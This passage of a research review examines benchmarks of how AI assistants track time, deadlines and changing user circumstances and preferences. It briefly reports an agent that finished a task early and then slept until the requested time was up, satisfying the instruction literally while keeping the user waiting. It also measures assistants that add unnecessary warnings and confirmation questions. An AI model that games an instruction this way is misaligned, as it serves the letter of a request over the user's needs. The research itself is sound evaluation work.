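Tracking the time helped one model more than the countdown did, helped another less, and did not help the third. The other remedy, repeating the original limit in every message, was less effective than the countdown for all three.

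The countdown produced a statistically clear improvement in five of the ten model configurations in the main experiment. Some of the others hardly ever reached a deal under any condition, so their results are weak evidence about how models handle time. In a second, harder negotiation, the deal rate never exceeded 5%, even with the countdown. No people took part, so it is unclear how well humans would do if they heard the time limit only once and had no clock.

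Both negotiators faced the same deadline, so the experiment didn't directly test whether a model can recognise urgency in someone else. But it does suggest a risk that a user who mentions at the start of a conversation that they have to leave at 3:00 may still be getting long, exploratory answers at 2:55.

Overlooking someone's deadline also leads to wrong conclusions about what they want, as in the earlier example of the job offer that lapsed the same night. If a candidate accepts a modest offer in the final seconds, an assistant that thinks there was plenty of time left will overestimate how much they liked it, and may settle for too little when it next negotiates for them.

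Models handle urgency more easily when the user states it. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions on everyday knowledge, mathematics and science, with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The models gave hurried users shorter answers that were about as accurate. But people often leave others to infer that they are in a hurry. A user might write at 8:52 that their train leaves at nine, which would be enough for a friend to know to keep the reply short.

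TIMEBench, from *TIME* (Das, 2026), tests inferences of this kind with 77 short scenarios in which timestamps show that something about the situation has changed. The seven categories include returning after a long gap, imminent deadlines, time zones and impossible dates. In the deadline scenarios, a good reply is brisk when minutes matter, doesn't interfere when help is about to arrive, and explains more fully once the emergency is over. The largest open model tested, Qwen3-32B, met a scenario's goal 37.4% of the time when it reasoned first and 31.8% when it didn't.

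After training, the model's score rose to 64.8%. The last stage of training used 128 varied conversations to teach the model to reason briefly when something in the dialogue, often the time, suggested that its assumptions might be out of date. It then wrote about 84 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per answer, compared with 911 before. As in TicToc, the amount of reasoning mattered less than whether the model reasoned about the time at all.

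The gain is probably larger than it would be on an independent test. Das developed the scenarios alongside the training method, and the training deliberately covered gaps and deadlines, though not these scenarios. All the models came from one family, and a single language model judged the answers.

### Remembering to act at the right time

Users also ask assistants to do things later, such as send a reminder at nine. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for the ability to carry out an intention at the right moment. It requires both remembering the intention and noticing that the moment has come.

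*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week, in which people play through the days of a week and have to remember errands. At each of the benchmark's 80 steps, the model chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any pending task is due, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. The time is hidden unless the model requests it. In the basic set-up, eight models requested hidden information of any kind, including the time, only 106 times in 640 combined steps.

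The researchers scored the models with F1, which penalises both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong actions + missed tasks)

The basic set-up averaged 60.0%. The best of eight set-ups, in which models could choose to receive regular prompts to check their surroundings, averaged 65.1%. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with it. (The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as GPT-5.4's own score, but the detailed results show that it is the average for all eight models.)

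When all eight models were prompted every half hour, they completed 60.4% of the tasks that depended on the clock, up from 54.7% with optional prompts. But their wrong actions rose from 178 to 489 in total, and average F1 fell to 57.8%. They did even worse on tasks that the user later changed, completing fewer than half in every set-up.

In PM-Bench, someone has told the model what to do. But people often mention a constraint without asking for a reminder, because they expect a listener to see why it matters. For example, if a user said that the casserole needs 45 minutes in the oven, chatted about something else, and then announced that they were going out for a two-hour walk, a friend would mention the oven.

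*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,265 tasks of this type, some of which involve deadlines. In the deadline tasks, GPT-4.1 gave the necessary warning 58.7% of the time, and 81.1% of the time if the user had originally added a general request to speak up if they forgot something. When the message that should have triggered the warning also contained an unrelated request, the rate fell to 35.0% without the general request and 51.0% with it.

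The models failed even though they still had the information. Across all kinds of task, GPT-4o answered direct questions about the constraint correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. At that length, it gave the warning unprompted less than 40% of the time, compared with more than 90% when the conversation contained nothing else. A test that only measures whether a model can recall what the user said would therefore miss most of these failures.

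Stronger reasoning led to more of the necessary warnings but also to unnecessary ones. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 gave 98.2% of the necessary warnings when the user's message contained nothing else. In control conversations where the danger was already over, it gave no warning only 43.9% of the time. GPT-4o gave no warning in 82.7% of these controls, but it missed many real problems. Zhang and colleagues included no such controls for the deadline tasks, so it isn't known how often models warn people about deadlines they have already met.

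An assistant misjudges the user both when it misses a warning and when it gives an unnecessary one. If it says nothing about the casserole, it acts as though the user cares only about the walk. Reminding them about an oven they have already turned off treats them as careless, and someone who gets many such reminders may start ignoring the reminders altogether.

### Judging how long things take

An assistant needs to know how long its own work takes in order to tell someone whether there is time to finish something before a meeting. Models can partly judge this from the amount of text. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, models saw two answers of very different lengths and had to pick the one that took longer to write. Without timing information, they were right 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by comparing the lengths. When the researchers added timestamps showing that the shorter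 answer had taken longer, one small model's accuracy fell to 27%, while the two reasoning models scored 98% or above.

Estimating an actual duration is harder. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models from four families how long 68 tasks would take them. Their estimates were four to seven times too high, and they predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. The models appear to have learned from text how long such work takes people, but not how fast they themselves work. Given such an overestimate, a user with five minutes to spare might abandon a task that the assistant could have finished in one minute.

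The newest evidence is *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026), which tested three agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on 222 tasks ranging from exam questions to research projects. The agents' forecasts of how long a task would take were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. When Sol estimated how long a finished task had taken, it was usually within about 7% of the true time, because the log of its work contained timestamps. With those and other clues removed, Sol was typically wrong by a factor of more than five, and the other two agents by a factor of about 2.6.

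The researchers also told the agents to work on each task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, so it overran short requests and stopped early on long ones.

But someone who says "work on this for an hour" may want the best result an hour can produce, or may have guessed that the task would take that long, rather than want exactly an hour of work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up. This followed the instruction literally but kept the user waiting for a finished result.

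More time sometimes helped. On one computer task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60. But on nearly two thirds of the tasks, the longest requested time earned the same score as the shortest, despite typically being 16 times as long. An agent that finishes early could say so and ask whether to continue, since the user may prefer to have the answer now.

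## When circumstances change but the preference may not

A saved note about a deadline goes out of date on a known day. A life event can make a note out of date on any day, and the person may only mention the event in passing. For example, a user tells an assistant that they love their daily ten-mile bike ride to the office because it wakes them up. Later, they complain that their doctor wants a cast to stay on their leg for at least six more weeks. They don't mention cycling, but a friend would realise that they aren't riding to work at the moment. The example comes from the design of STALE, a benchmark described below.

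### Four explanations and a test

When something a person said no longer seems to fit, there are at least four possible explanations:

- **Their circumstances changed.** The office moved 40 miles away, so cycling there is no longer practical.
- **Their preference changed.** They could still cycle, but they have come to prefer reading on the train.
- **The change is temporary.** They will ride again when the leg has healed.
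- **The first reading was wrong.** They liked being outdoors in the morning, and the assistant saved this as a love of cycling.

More than one can be true at once, since a broken leg is both a change of circumstances and a temporary one.

A useful test is to ask whether the old choice would return if the circumstance were reversed. A preference connects circumstances to choices, which we can write as

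choice = f(options, circumstances)

A broken leg changes a user's circumstances but may not change their preference f. If it doesn't, the user will go back to cycling once the leg heals. If they would take the train even with two healthy legs, then either f has changed or the assistant was wrong about it from the start. To tell which, the assistant needs evidence about the past, such as whether the user also cycled at weekends.

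The test doesn't show how long a change will last. The cyclist would ride again if the office moved back, but nobody expects it to. Circumstances can also change people. Someone who broke a leg in a collision may be afraid of traffic by the time it heals, so the answer to the test can go out of date.

An assistant that ignores the injury will recommend a cycling route to someone in a cast. If it instead deletes the person's preference for cycling, it will get tomorrow's journey right, but three months later it will still plan journeys by taxi and won't suggest a cycling holiday.

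An assistant that doesn't realize the user's leg is in a cast will count each taxi ride as evidence that the user doesn't care for cycling, although almost anyone with that injury would take a taxi. An observer who thinks spoiled milk is fresh makes a similar mistake about the person who threw it away.

A better record would keep the love of cycling, mark the bike commute as paused, and note roughly when it might resume. "At least six more weeks" is a minimum, and a healed leg may need time to regain strength. After two months, the assistant should therefore ask how the leg is before suggesting a bike or a taxi.

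### What STALE tests

*STALE and CUP-Mem* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such changes. The researchers use the term "implicit conflict" for cases where a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly contradicting it. A reader needs context and common sense to notice the conflict.

Half of the 400 scenarios are direct conflicts, in which both statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who has been based in Seattle for years later mentions setting up utilities at a new place in Austin. The other half are propagated conflicts, in which a change in one part of the user's life undermines a fact about another, as in the example of the cast and the bike commute. In another, a user who usually sees friends two evenings a week starts working night shifts and has only one evening free.

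Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers checked and edited them. They placed each pair of statements in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens in total, and filtered out other conversations that might bear on the change. Each scenario has three questions, making 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, they are:

- **A direct question.** Does the user still commute to the office by bike?
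- **A question with a stale premise.** Since the user enjoys their ten-mile bike commute, what new scenic route could they take to work tomorrow?
- **A request for a plan.** The user has to be at the office for a meeting tomorrow morning and asks for the best way to get there.

The table shows the percentage of each kind of question that four models answered correctly, in the order direct question / stale premise / plan.

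| Model | Direct conflicts | Propagated conflicts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 10 / 42.5 | 21 / 9 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |

On direct conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always recognised that the old fact was no longer true when asked about it, but it usually went along with requests that assumed it still was. People often make such requests because they forget what they have told an assistant or don't notice that a plan no longer works. Recognising a change is not always easier than acting on it, though. On propagated conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 did better at planning than at answering direct questions.

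A smaller Gemini model graded the answers. Its grades matched people's on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and where they differed, the model was usually too strict. It rejected about one in six of the plans that people accepted, so the true planning scores may be somewhat higher.

The newest models in the table date from early 2026, and later ones may do considerably better. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method for managing the memory of systems with several agents. With a Gemini model, the method scored about 90% on propagated conflicts in two of its three groups of episodes, and even a simpler baseline scored 70% to 78% on them. But the set-up differs from the original one, so these scores can't be compared directly with those in the table.

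STALE dates each question so that the new circumstance still applies, which for a six-week cast means asking within six weeks. It therefore never tests whether an assistant suggests cycling again after the cast comes off, and an assistant that permanently deleted its record of the cyclist's love of cycling could still get full marks.

### Finding the new fact and not using it

Many assistants rely on a memory framework, software that saves notes from conversations and retrieves the relevant ones later. The researchers tested five existing frameworks with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8% overall, and the others scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. GPT-4o mini scored 8.7% with no framework.

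LightMem usually found the new information, which was among the 20 notes it retrieved for 77.5% of the direct and stale-premise questions and 67.8% of the planning requests. Even when the notes included the new information, the answer was wrong for 56.1% of direct questions, 99.0% of stale-premise questions and 78.6% of planning requests.

Part of the problem arose earlier, when LightMem saved the new information. In 60.5% of cases, the three notes it retrieved for comparison included the old one, but it classified only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. Both versions therefore stayed in memory with equal standing, and which one the model used could depend on the wording of the question. When asked whether the user still lived in Seattle, the model answered that they had moved to Austin. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it retrieved the Seattle note first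 and the best Austin note tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

### Settling the conflict when the news arrives

The researchers' remedy, CUPMem, decides what still holds when new information comes in, before anyone asks a question. For the cyclist, it would work as follows:

1. **Extract the new state.** After the conversation about the cast, a language model records that the user has limited mobility. It files this under one of ten areas of life, such as health, work or transport.
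2. **Search for related entries.** CUPMem looks at other entries about health, then at areas that the change might affect. Reduced mobility could affect travel, so it finds the bike commute. It also runs a limited search of everything else.
3. **Judge each old entry.** A language model decides whether to keep the entry, replace it or mark it as stale. If the old entry is unsafe to rely on but nothing shows what has replaced it, CUPMem marks the current state as unknown. Stale entries stay in an archive.
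4. **Answer from what is still in force.** When someone asks for a scenic cycling route to work, CUPMem first identifies what the question assumes. It finds that the commute has lapsed and stops the model from relying on it.

With this method, GPT-4o mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. For direct conflicts, it got 91% of direct questions and 78% of stale premises right, but only 32% of plans. For propagated conflicts, the figures were 89%, 75% and 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made better plans without the method, scoring 71% for direct conflicts and 55% for propagated ones.

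Planning may be harder because the request doesn't indicate which old fact matters. "Does the user still cycle to work?" points to the relevant memory entry, but for a question about getting to a meeting, the model has to infer that how the user travels is relevant. GPT-4o mini is also a weak planner, and a stronger model might make better use of the same memory.

CUPMem stores lasting preferences separately from the current way of commuting, so it could keep the love of cycling while marking the commute as stale. But its entries have no separate field for when a restriction ends. Unless the text of the note includes the end date, the system has to wait for the user to mention that the cast is off.

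### Checking the reply for unstated assumptions

A reply can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. If an assistant tells the cyclist to leave at 8:00 and allow time for a shower at the office, it assumes a bike ride, but no sentence in the reply is false.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, show that this makes ordinary fact-checking unreliable here. They had GPT-5.5 list the assumptions in draft replies and check them against the user's history. It caught the outdated assumption in 88% of replies to direct questions and in all replies to questions with an outdated premise, but in only 38% of plans.

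Their system, StateAuditor, also works in the other direction, listing what has changed in the user's life and then checking whether the draft fits each current fact. For the cyclist, it would start from the cast and check whether the plan works for someone wearing one. A language model proposes each change and quotes the old and new statements. Ordinary code then checks that both quotations come from the history and that the new one came later. Finally, a language model rewrites the draft if necessary.

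Sun and He ran this on all of STALE. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the drafts from retrieved excerpts, and they scored 39.5%. Sonnet 5 might have done better or worse with the whole history. An earlier version of StateAuditor raised the score to 68.6%, and the final version raised it to 73.6%. Most of the gain between the two versions came from plans and stale premises. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the step that proposes changes, scored 69.2%.

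The code can confirm where the quotations came from and which is newer, but not whether the newer one replaces the older one. In a test with deliberately bad proposals, it rejected all 900 that broke its rules on sources, order or form. It also accepted all 290 in which the newer quotation was genuine but didn't replace the older one.

Extra checking can also annoy users whose circumstances haven't changed. On examples with no conflict, the full version altered 80% of replies, mostly by adding a confirmation question. Depending on which model judged them, 56% to 94% of those questions were unnecessary. A version that only repaired clear errors altered 3% of such replies and still scored 72.3% on STALE. Sun and He recommend this version wherever needless questions are a serious drawback.

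### When a conflict is only a guess

Some of STALE's labels depend on debatable inferences. One user worries about coastal damp getting in around the windows when the frost arrives in late October. Later, the user talks about sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the drip irrigation for agave and ocotillo, which are desert plants. STALE takes this to mean that the user's surroundings have changed, so advice about damp is out of date. That is quite likely, but the user could be looking after a relative's house.

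In another example, a scorpion in a boot is supposed to show that the user has left Portland, although a trip would explain it too. How strong this evidence is depends on how many people move and how many travel. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who lived in Portland six months ago, 20 have since moved to the desert and 30 are visiting it today. If both groups are equally likely to find scorpions in their boots, the probability that the user has moved is

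20 / (20 + 30) = 40%

Suppose the user mentions another scorpion two months later. Few trips last that long, so perhaps only one of the 30 visitors would be in the desert on both dates. The probability of a move is then 20/21, or about 95%. Knowing how long trips usually last makes it reasonable to infer a move, which was only a guess after the first mention.

Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates*, examined how many of the changes in STALE are established. They count a change as established only if the new statement concerns the same person, attribute and scope, describes something current or completed, and is incompatible with the old one. If an annotator has to write "assuming..." to reach that conclusion, the change is only suggested. By this standard, 72 of the 179 pairs they relabelled contained an established change (59 of 89 direct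 conflicts and 13 of 90 propagated ones).

The other 107 labels may still be right. Propagated conflicts link two different attributes by design, so most fail the rule automatically. The leg cast example would fail too, even though hardly anyone cycles to work in a cast. Chen and Le's rule is for deciding whether to delete a stored claim, which requires more certainty than planning tomorrow's journey. If there is a 40% chance that the user has left Portland, an assistant should keep the old address, but it should ask before booking a table there if a wrong booking would be more than 2.5 times as much trouble as the question.

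Models sometimes delete facts after only a hint that they have changed. Chen and Le tested Jev, a fast model designed for simple decisions. Asked for a yes-or-no judgment, it would have retired 39.2% of the claims for which a change was only suggested. With fuller instructions and the user's earlier message, this fell to 15.5%, but the share of established changes it caught also fell, from 93.1% to 77.8%. When run with a small open model, the update step of Mem0, a widely used memory framework, retired only 8.2% of the claims for which a change was only suggested, but it caught just a third of the established changes.

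The exact rates are uncertain because language models supplied most of the labels. Even with the fuller instructions, Jev retired 48.0% of the 25 suggested changes that a person had labelled, but the models had disagreed on many of these cases.

STALE can't detect this kind of error because every scenario contains a change. An assistant that doubted every old fact would do well on the direct questions, where the grader accepts a reply that recognises the old information may no longer be valid. It would have more trouble with the plans, where vague answers fail. But failing vague answers could also penalise an assistant that sensibly asked where the user was living before giving advice about the house.

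### When the old answer is still right

StateMemBench, the benchmark in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 234 scenarios about research projects, shopping and personal finance. In some, a later event seems to undermine an earlier decision, but the decision still holds. An assistant that discards old information too readily will get these scenarios wrong.

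StateMemBench also makes the links between facts explicit. For example, a conversation might state that a certain number of annotations requires five outside annotators. If the number of annotations changes, the model has to update the staffing, but it doesn't have to infer that the two are connected. The researchers also worked out in advance which answer a model would give if it relied on the outdated fact, so they could distinguish that error from others.

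Models did badly even with the links stated. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of questions correctly with the whole conversation in its prompt and gave the predicted wrong answer 64.0% of the time. So unstated or debatable inferences can't be the only reason for the low scores on STALE. The researchers' system, StateMem, records how facts depend on each other and raised the score to 36.3%. They regard its advantage as an upper bound because they designed both StateMem and the benchmark around the same kinds of error.

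When a fact changes, StateMem marks everything that depends on it for rechecking. This step helped with the kinds of question it was meant for, but in long conversations it lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on questions where the old answer was still right. Without this step, StateMem did slightly better overall, at 37.3%. An assistant that follows every possible consequence of a change can therefore discard things that still hold, such as the user's love of cycling when it hears about the cast.

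A simpler remedy helped more when the conversation fitted in the prompt. Before answering, the model wrote a short history of each relevant fact, from its first value through every revision to the current one. In a sample of 60 scenarios, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score with Mem0 from 28.3% to 71.7%. General notes of the same length raised it only to 56.7%, so the chronological order and the rules for resolving conflicts accounted for some of the gain.

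Some StateMemBench scenarios include a temporary exception that ends, which is closer to the case of a cyclist whose injured leg heals than anything in STALE. Those conversations contain the information needed to tell that the exception is over. But a cyclist may never mention that their leg has healed, so an assistant would have to judge from the elapsed time when to ask.

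## When the preference itself has changed

The cyclist in a cast will probably ride again, because the injury changed their circumstances and not what they enjoy. Sometimes the preference itself changes. *HorizonBench* describes a user who likes the assistant to help her think through problems by asking Socratic questions instead of offering answers. She then becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct frameworks, but never mentions it. If she then asks for advice on choosing between respect and popularity, an assistant that replies with more questions is following her last stated preference, which is out of date.

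People have little reason to announce such changes. A new chief executive talks about the board and her lack of sleep without mentioning how she now likes an assistant to organise its advice, and she may not have noticed the change herself. Her latest explicit statement of the preference can therefore be months older than the change, and sorting her statements by date won't reveal that it is out of date. The assistant has to infer any new preference from her change of job, which may not have affected her preferences at all.

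### How often events change what people want

To measure how preferences change, HorizonBench followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. In each of seven surveys, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. Two weeks later, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

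The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this standard. The share depends heavily on how large a movement counts:

| Minimum movement in two to five of the six ratings | Share of events |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
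| 4 points | 6.6% |

Most events shifted preferences a little, and few overturned them. Large shifts were even rarer for any single preference. In the events that met the three-point standard, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings moved that far, so about 8% of the preferences that people expected an event to affect shifted markedly in this way (0.175 × 2.61 / 6 ≈ 0.076). This figure excludes events in which only one rating, or all six, moved by three points.

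An assistant that assumed a new preference after every event would therefore misread people much more often than one that assumed nothing had changed. Under the earlier rule for when to check, an 8% chance of a changed preference justifies a question only if acting on the outdated preference would be at least about 13 times as much trouble as asking. But the study covered experiences that people had planned two weeks ahead, and a serious illness or a first child presumably changes more.

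Even 17.5% may be too high, because ratings also vary for no particular reason. The estimate excludes events that people cancelled or postponed, so it doesn't show how much the ratings would have changed without the event. The participants were also an unusual group, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's moral choices vary. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, they asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was harder. Someone who departs from their usual answer 10% of the time will answer the same question differently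 on two occasions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if their preference hasn't changed.

Knowing about a life event makes it easier to tell a real change from this kind of noise. Suppose that 15% of events reverse a certain preference, and that people's choices match their preference 90% of the time. If someone makes one choice that goes against their old preference after such an event, the probability that the preference has changed is

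(0.15 × 0.9) / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1) ≈ 0.61

After a life event, a second contrary choice raises the probability that the preference has changed to 93%. If nothing has happened to explain a change and the initial probability was only 1%, a single contrary choice raises it to just 8%. An assistant should therefore treat a life event as a reason to take the next few choices more seriously, not as proof of a new preference.

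### Testing models on unstated changes

The researchers used their human data to set up a program that simulates users. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five connected preferences. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, but later conversations may reveal them. The resulting benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, each with a six-month history averaging 163,000 tokens.

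In each question, a model chooses which of five replies best suits the user. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference. For example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia tells the assistant after a break-up that its gentle imagery helped. Over the next two months, which include a fire at her restaurant and her winning a heritage award, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate about rezoning her block, she asks for a jolt of confidence. The outdated reply is a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, and the right one is a three-step plan for the next day. All five replies would suit the occasion, so the right choice depends on her current preference.

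The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and the average was 26.3%. When models answered a question about a changed preference incorrectly, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, that rate would be 25%, and all 25 models exceeded it.

Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing, but the way the questions were selected makes scores this low more likely. The researchers gave each question to five models without the user's history and kept it only if all five got it wrong, which removed more than 90% of the candidates. In the remaining questions, the right reply tends to seem worse than the others to someone who doesn't know the user. A model that picks whichever reply seems best in general will therefore do worse than one that guesses at random. When the researchers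 also kept questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points.

The models also did badly when the preference hadn't changed. They averaged 27.9% on unchanged preferences and 25.1% on changed ones, a gap of only 2.7 points before rounding. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences, so the gap is probably real, but most of the difficulty is in working out any preference from such a long history.

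The outdated reply's share of errors also depended on which model wrote the question. It was 38.2% on questions by OpenAI's o3, 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the benchmark. The 981 questions by o3 therefore raised the average substantially, to 29.2%. The gap in accuracy between changed and unchanged preferences varied less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three question writers.

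Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a separate set of questions, the researchers tested preferences within two weeks of the user last expressing them, and the gap widened to 5.7 points.

### Missing the change with the evidence in view

A more direct test used 200 questions and two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers cut each history down to about 5,000 tokens, keeping only the conversations that showed the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

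| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |

Removing irrelevant history didn't help, so it wasn't the problem. The added sentence did help, and a paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words. They often failed to infer the new preference from the evidence they had. They did worse when the life event was the only evidence. Astra got 20.2% of those questions right, compared with 35.2% when a later conversation also showed the new preference.

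But Astra still got half the questions wrong when the user had stated the change, so failing to infer it explains only some of the errors. The weakness also varies a lot between models, since Argon scored much higher.

Some of the intended answers are debatable, since a restaurant fire doesn't obviously make someone prefer step-by-step plans. The researchers gave three people the old preference and what the user had said about the event, and asked which of five preferences the user now had. The majority chose the intended one for 86.7% of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they were given the right conversation and knew which preference to consider. Still, doubtful answers can't explain most of the low scores. On the 42 questions where all three people chose the intended answer, the original 25 models averaged 29.9% with the full history, Astra scored 33.3% and Argon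 76.2%.

### Why a search misses the evidence

Many assistants search a user's history instead of reading all of it. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 only ten messages selected by a search, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the search method. The other four models they tested also did worse with every method.

A search usually ranks messages by how closely they resemble the question. The restaurant owner's request for confidence resembles her earlier request for comfort, which contains the outdated preference, but shares almost nothing with her account of the fire. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22.1%.

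Taking notes in advance didn't solve the problem either. Astra and Argon read the relevant conversations and wrote notes for later use. They were told to record any preference that had changed and why. When they answered from those notes, Astra scored 21.5% and Argon 42.0%, both lower than when they read the conversations directly.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, propose ranking past messages by how strongly they support the right answer. For a question q, a right answer a and a past message c, the score is

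log p(a | q, c) − log p(a | q)

A message that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6 scores log 3, or about 1.1, while a message on the same topic that leaves the probability at 0.2 scores 0. The right answer isn't known when the system is in use, so the researchers used examples with known answers to train a model to pick high-scoring messages. With a small Qwen model answering the questions, this method averaged 84.9% on four tests, compared with 65.6% for the best existing memory system.

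Qin and colleagues trained their model on other examples from the same four tests, so its lead may be smaller on other tests. It also chooses from a shortlist of messages that make the user's question more likely. An account of a fire does little to make a question about a radio debate more likely, so the shortlist could leave out the kind of evidence that HorizonBench requires.

### Interests that fade without an event

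Preferences can also change gradually, with no event to explain the change. Of the 1,554 interests in *PersonaMem-v3*, most lasted, 13% faded, 8% were emerging, and 1% were brief bursts. The data cover only 30 days, which is too short to tell a new hobby from a phase. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset also creates each user by sampling from the pooled activity of about ten similar people, so a fading interest may not reflect any one person losing interest.

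The benchmark tests whether assistants stop bringing up short-term interests, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, once those interests end. Another test has assistants rank social media posts while such an interest is active and after it ends. The table shows GPT-5.5's scores out of 100 for four ways of using the user's history.

| How GPT-5.5 used the history | Replies after an interest ended | Ranking posts before and after |
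|---|---|---|
| Notes that it wrote and kept revising | 80 | 46 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 73 | 56 |
| Searching files as an agent | 68 | 60 |
| Mem0 | 57 | 58 |

With Mem0, 51.4% of the replies relied on an outdated interest, compared with 25.7% when the model used its own notes. Mem0 stores short dated facts and retrieves those closest to the question. If a user was planning a cruise in May, that fact remains true and closely matches a question about holidays in July. A model that keeps rewriting its notes is more likely to drop the cruise. But the notes also lose detail, which may be why they did worst at ranking posts, where small differences matter.

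### Storing the grounds for a preference

A memory could also keep the information needed to judge whether a preference still holds. In the system that Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, describe, each belief about the user has four parts:

- the claim itself
- the evidence for it, such as the messages that support it
- its scope, meaning the situations where it applies
- its status, which is active, superseded by a newer preference, or retracted at the user's request

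For example, an order for oat milk might apply to only one delivery, so it wouldn't affect later orders. A small trained model reads the history and the current request, writes out the relevant beliefs, and passes them to the assistant.

On an earlier version of PersonaMem, an assistant using these beliefs answered 53.7% of questions correctly, compared with 48.9% for the best rival memory system. It scored 56.9% when given the whole history, which was about 60 times longer. A second assistant scored lower overall, but the three methods ranked in the same order.

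The evidence, scope and status labels added little. When Lu and colleagues trained the same system without them, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points for one assistant and 1.9 for the other. Most of the benefit came from training the small model to choose beliefs that suited the request.

In a set of controlled tests with ten questions of each type, two assistants each answered nine questions correctly when a newer preference had replaced an older one. When the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, one assistant answered one question correctly and the other answered two, although the memory had marked the preference as retracted every time. The assistants had the right label but usually didn't act on it, like the models that relied on passages they had identified as outdated.

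Retracting a preference also differs from no longer having it. A user who asks an assistant to forget that they love modernist architecture may still love it. The user is withdrawing permission to use the information, which is at most weak evidence that their taste has changed. An assistant that deletes the preference because it concludes the user no longer holds it has misread the user, even if its next reply is fine.

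Preferences that newer ones have replaced may also be worth keeping. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoArena* that a memory that holds only the latest state can lose an earlier rule that still applies somewhere else. Their system records each change along with the old version, the reason and the evidence. This raised average scores by only 1.5 points across tests of command-line work, software development and user preferences, but by 3.7 points when an assistant had to get a whole sequence of related tasks right.

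### Whether the newer preference should win

HorizonBench treats the user's current preference as the right one to follow. That is usually sensible, since the user has to live with the result today. But people sometimes make a decision now because they expect to want something else later.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

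The assistant can get every date right in this case and still face a conflict between Alice's first instruction and her current request for fast food. OpenAI's general rule that a later message overrides an earlier one of equal authority favours placing the order. But if the assistant always follows the later request, Alice can't use it to hold herself to a decision, which was the purpose of her first instruction. If it always follows the earlier one, a decision she made on one day will govern her meals permanently, even if she recovers or changes her mind.

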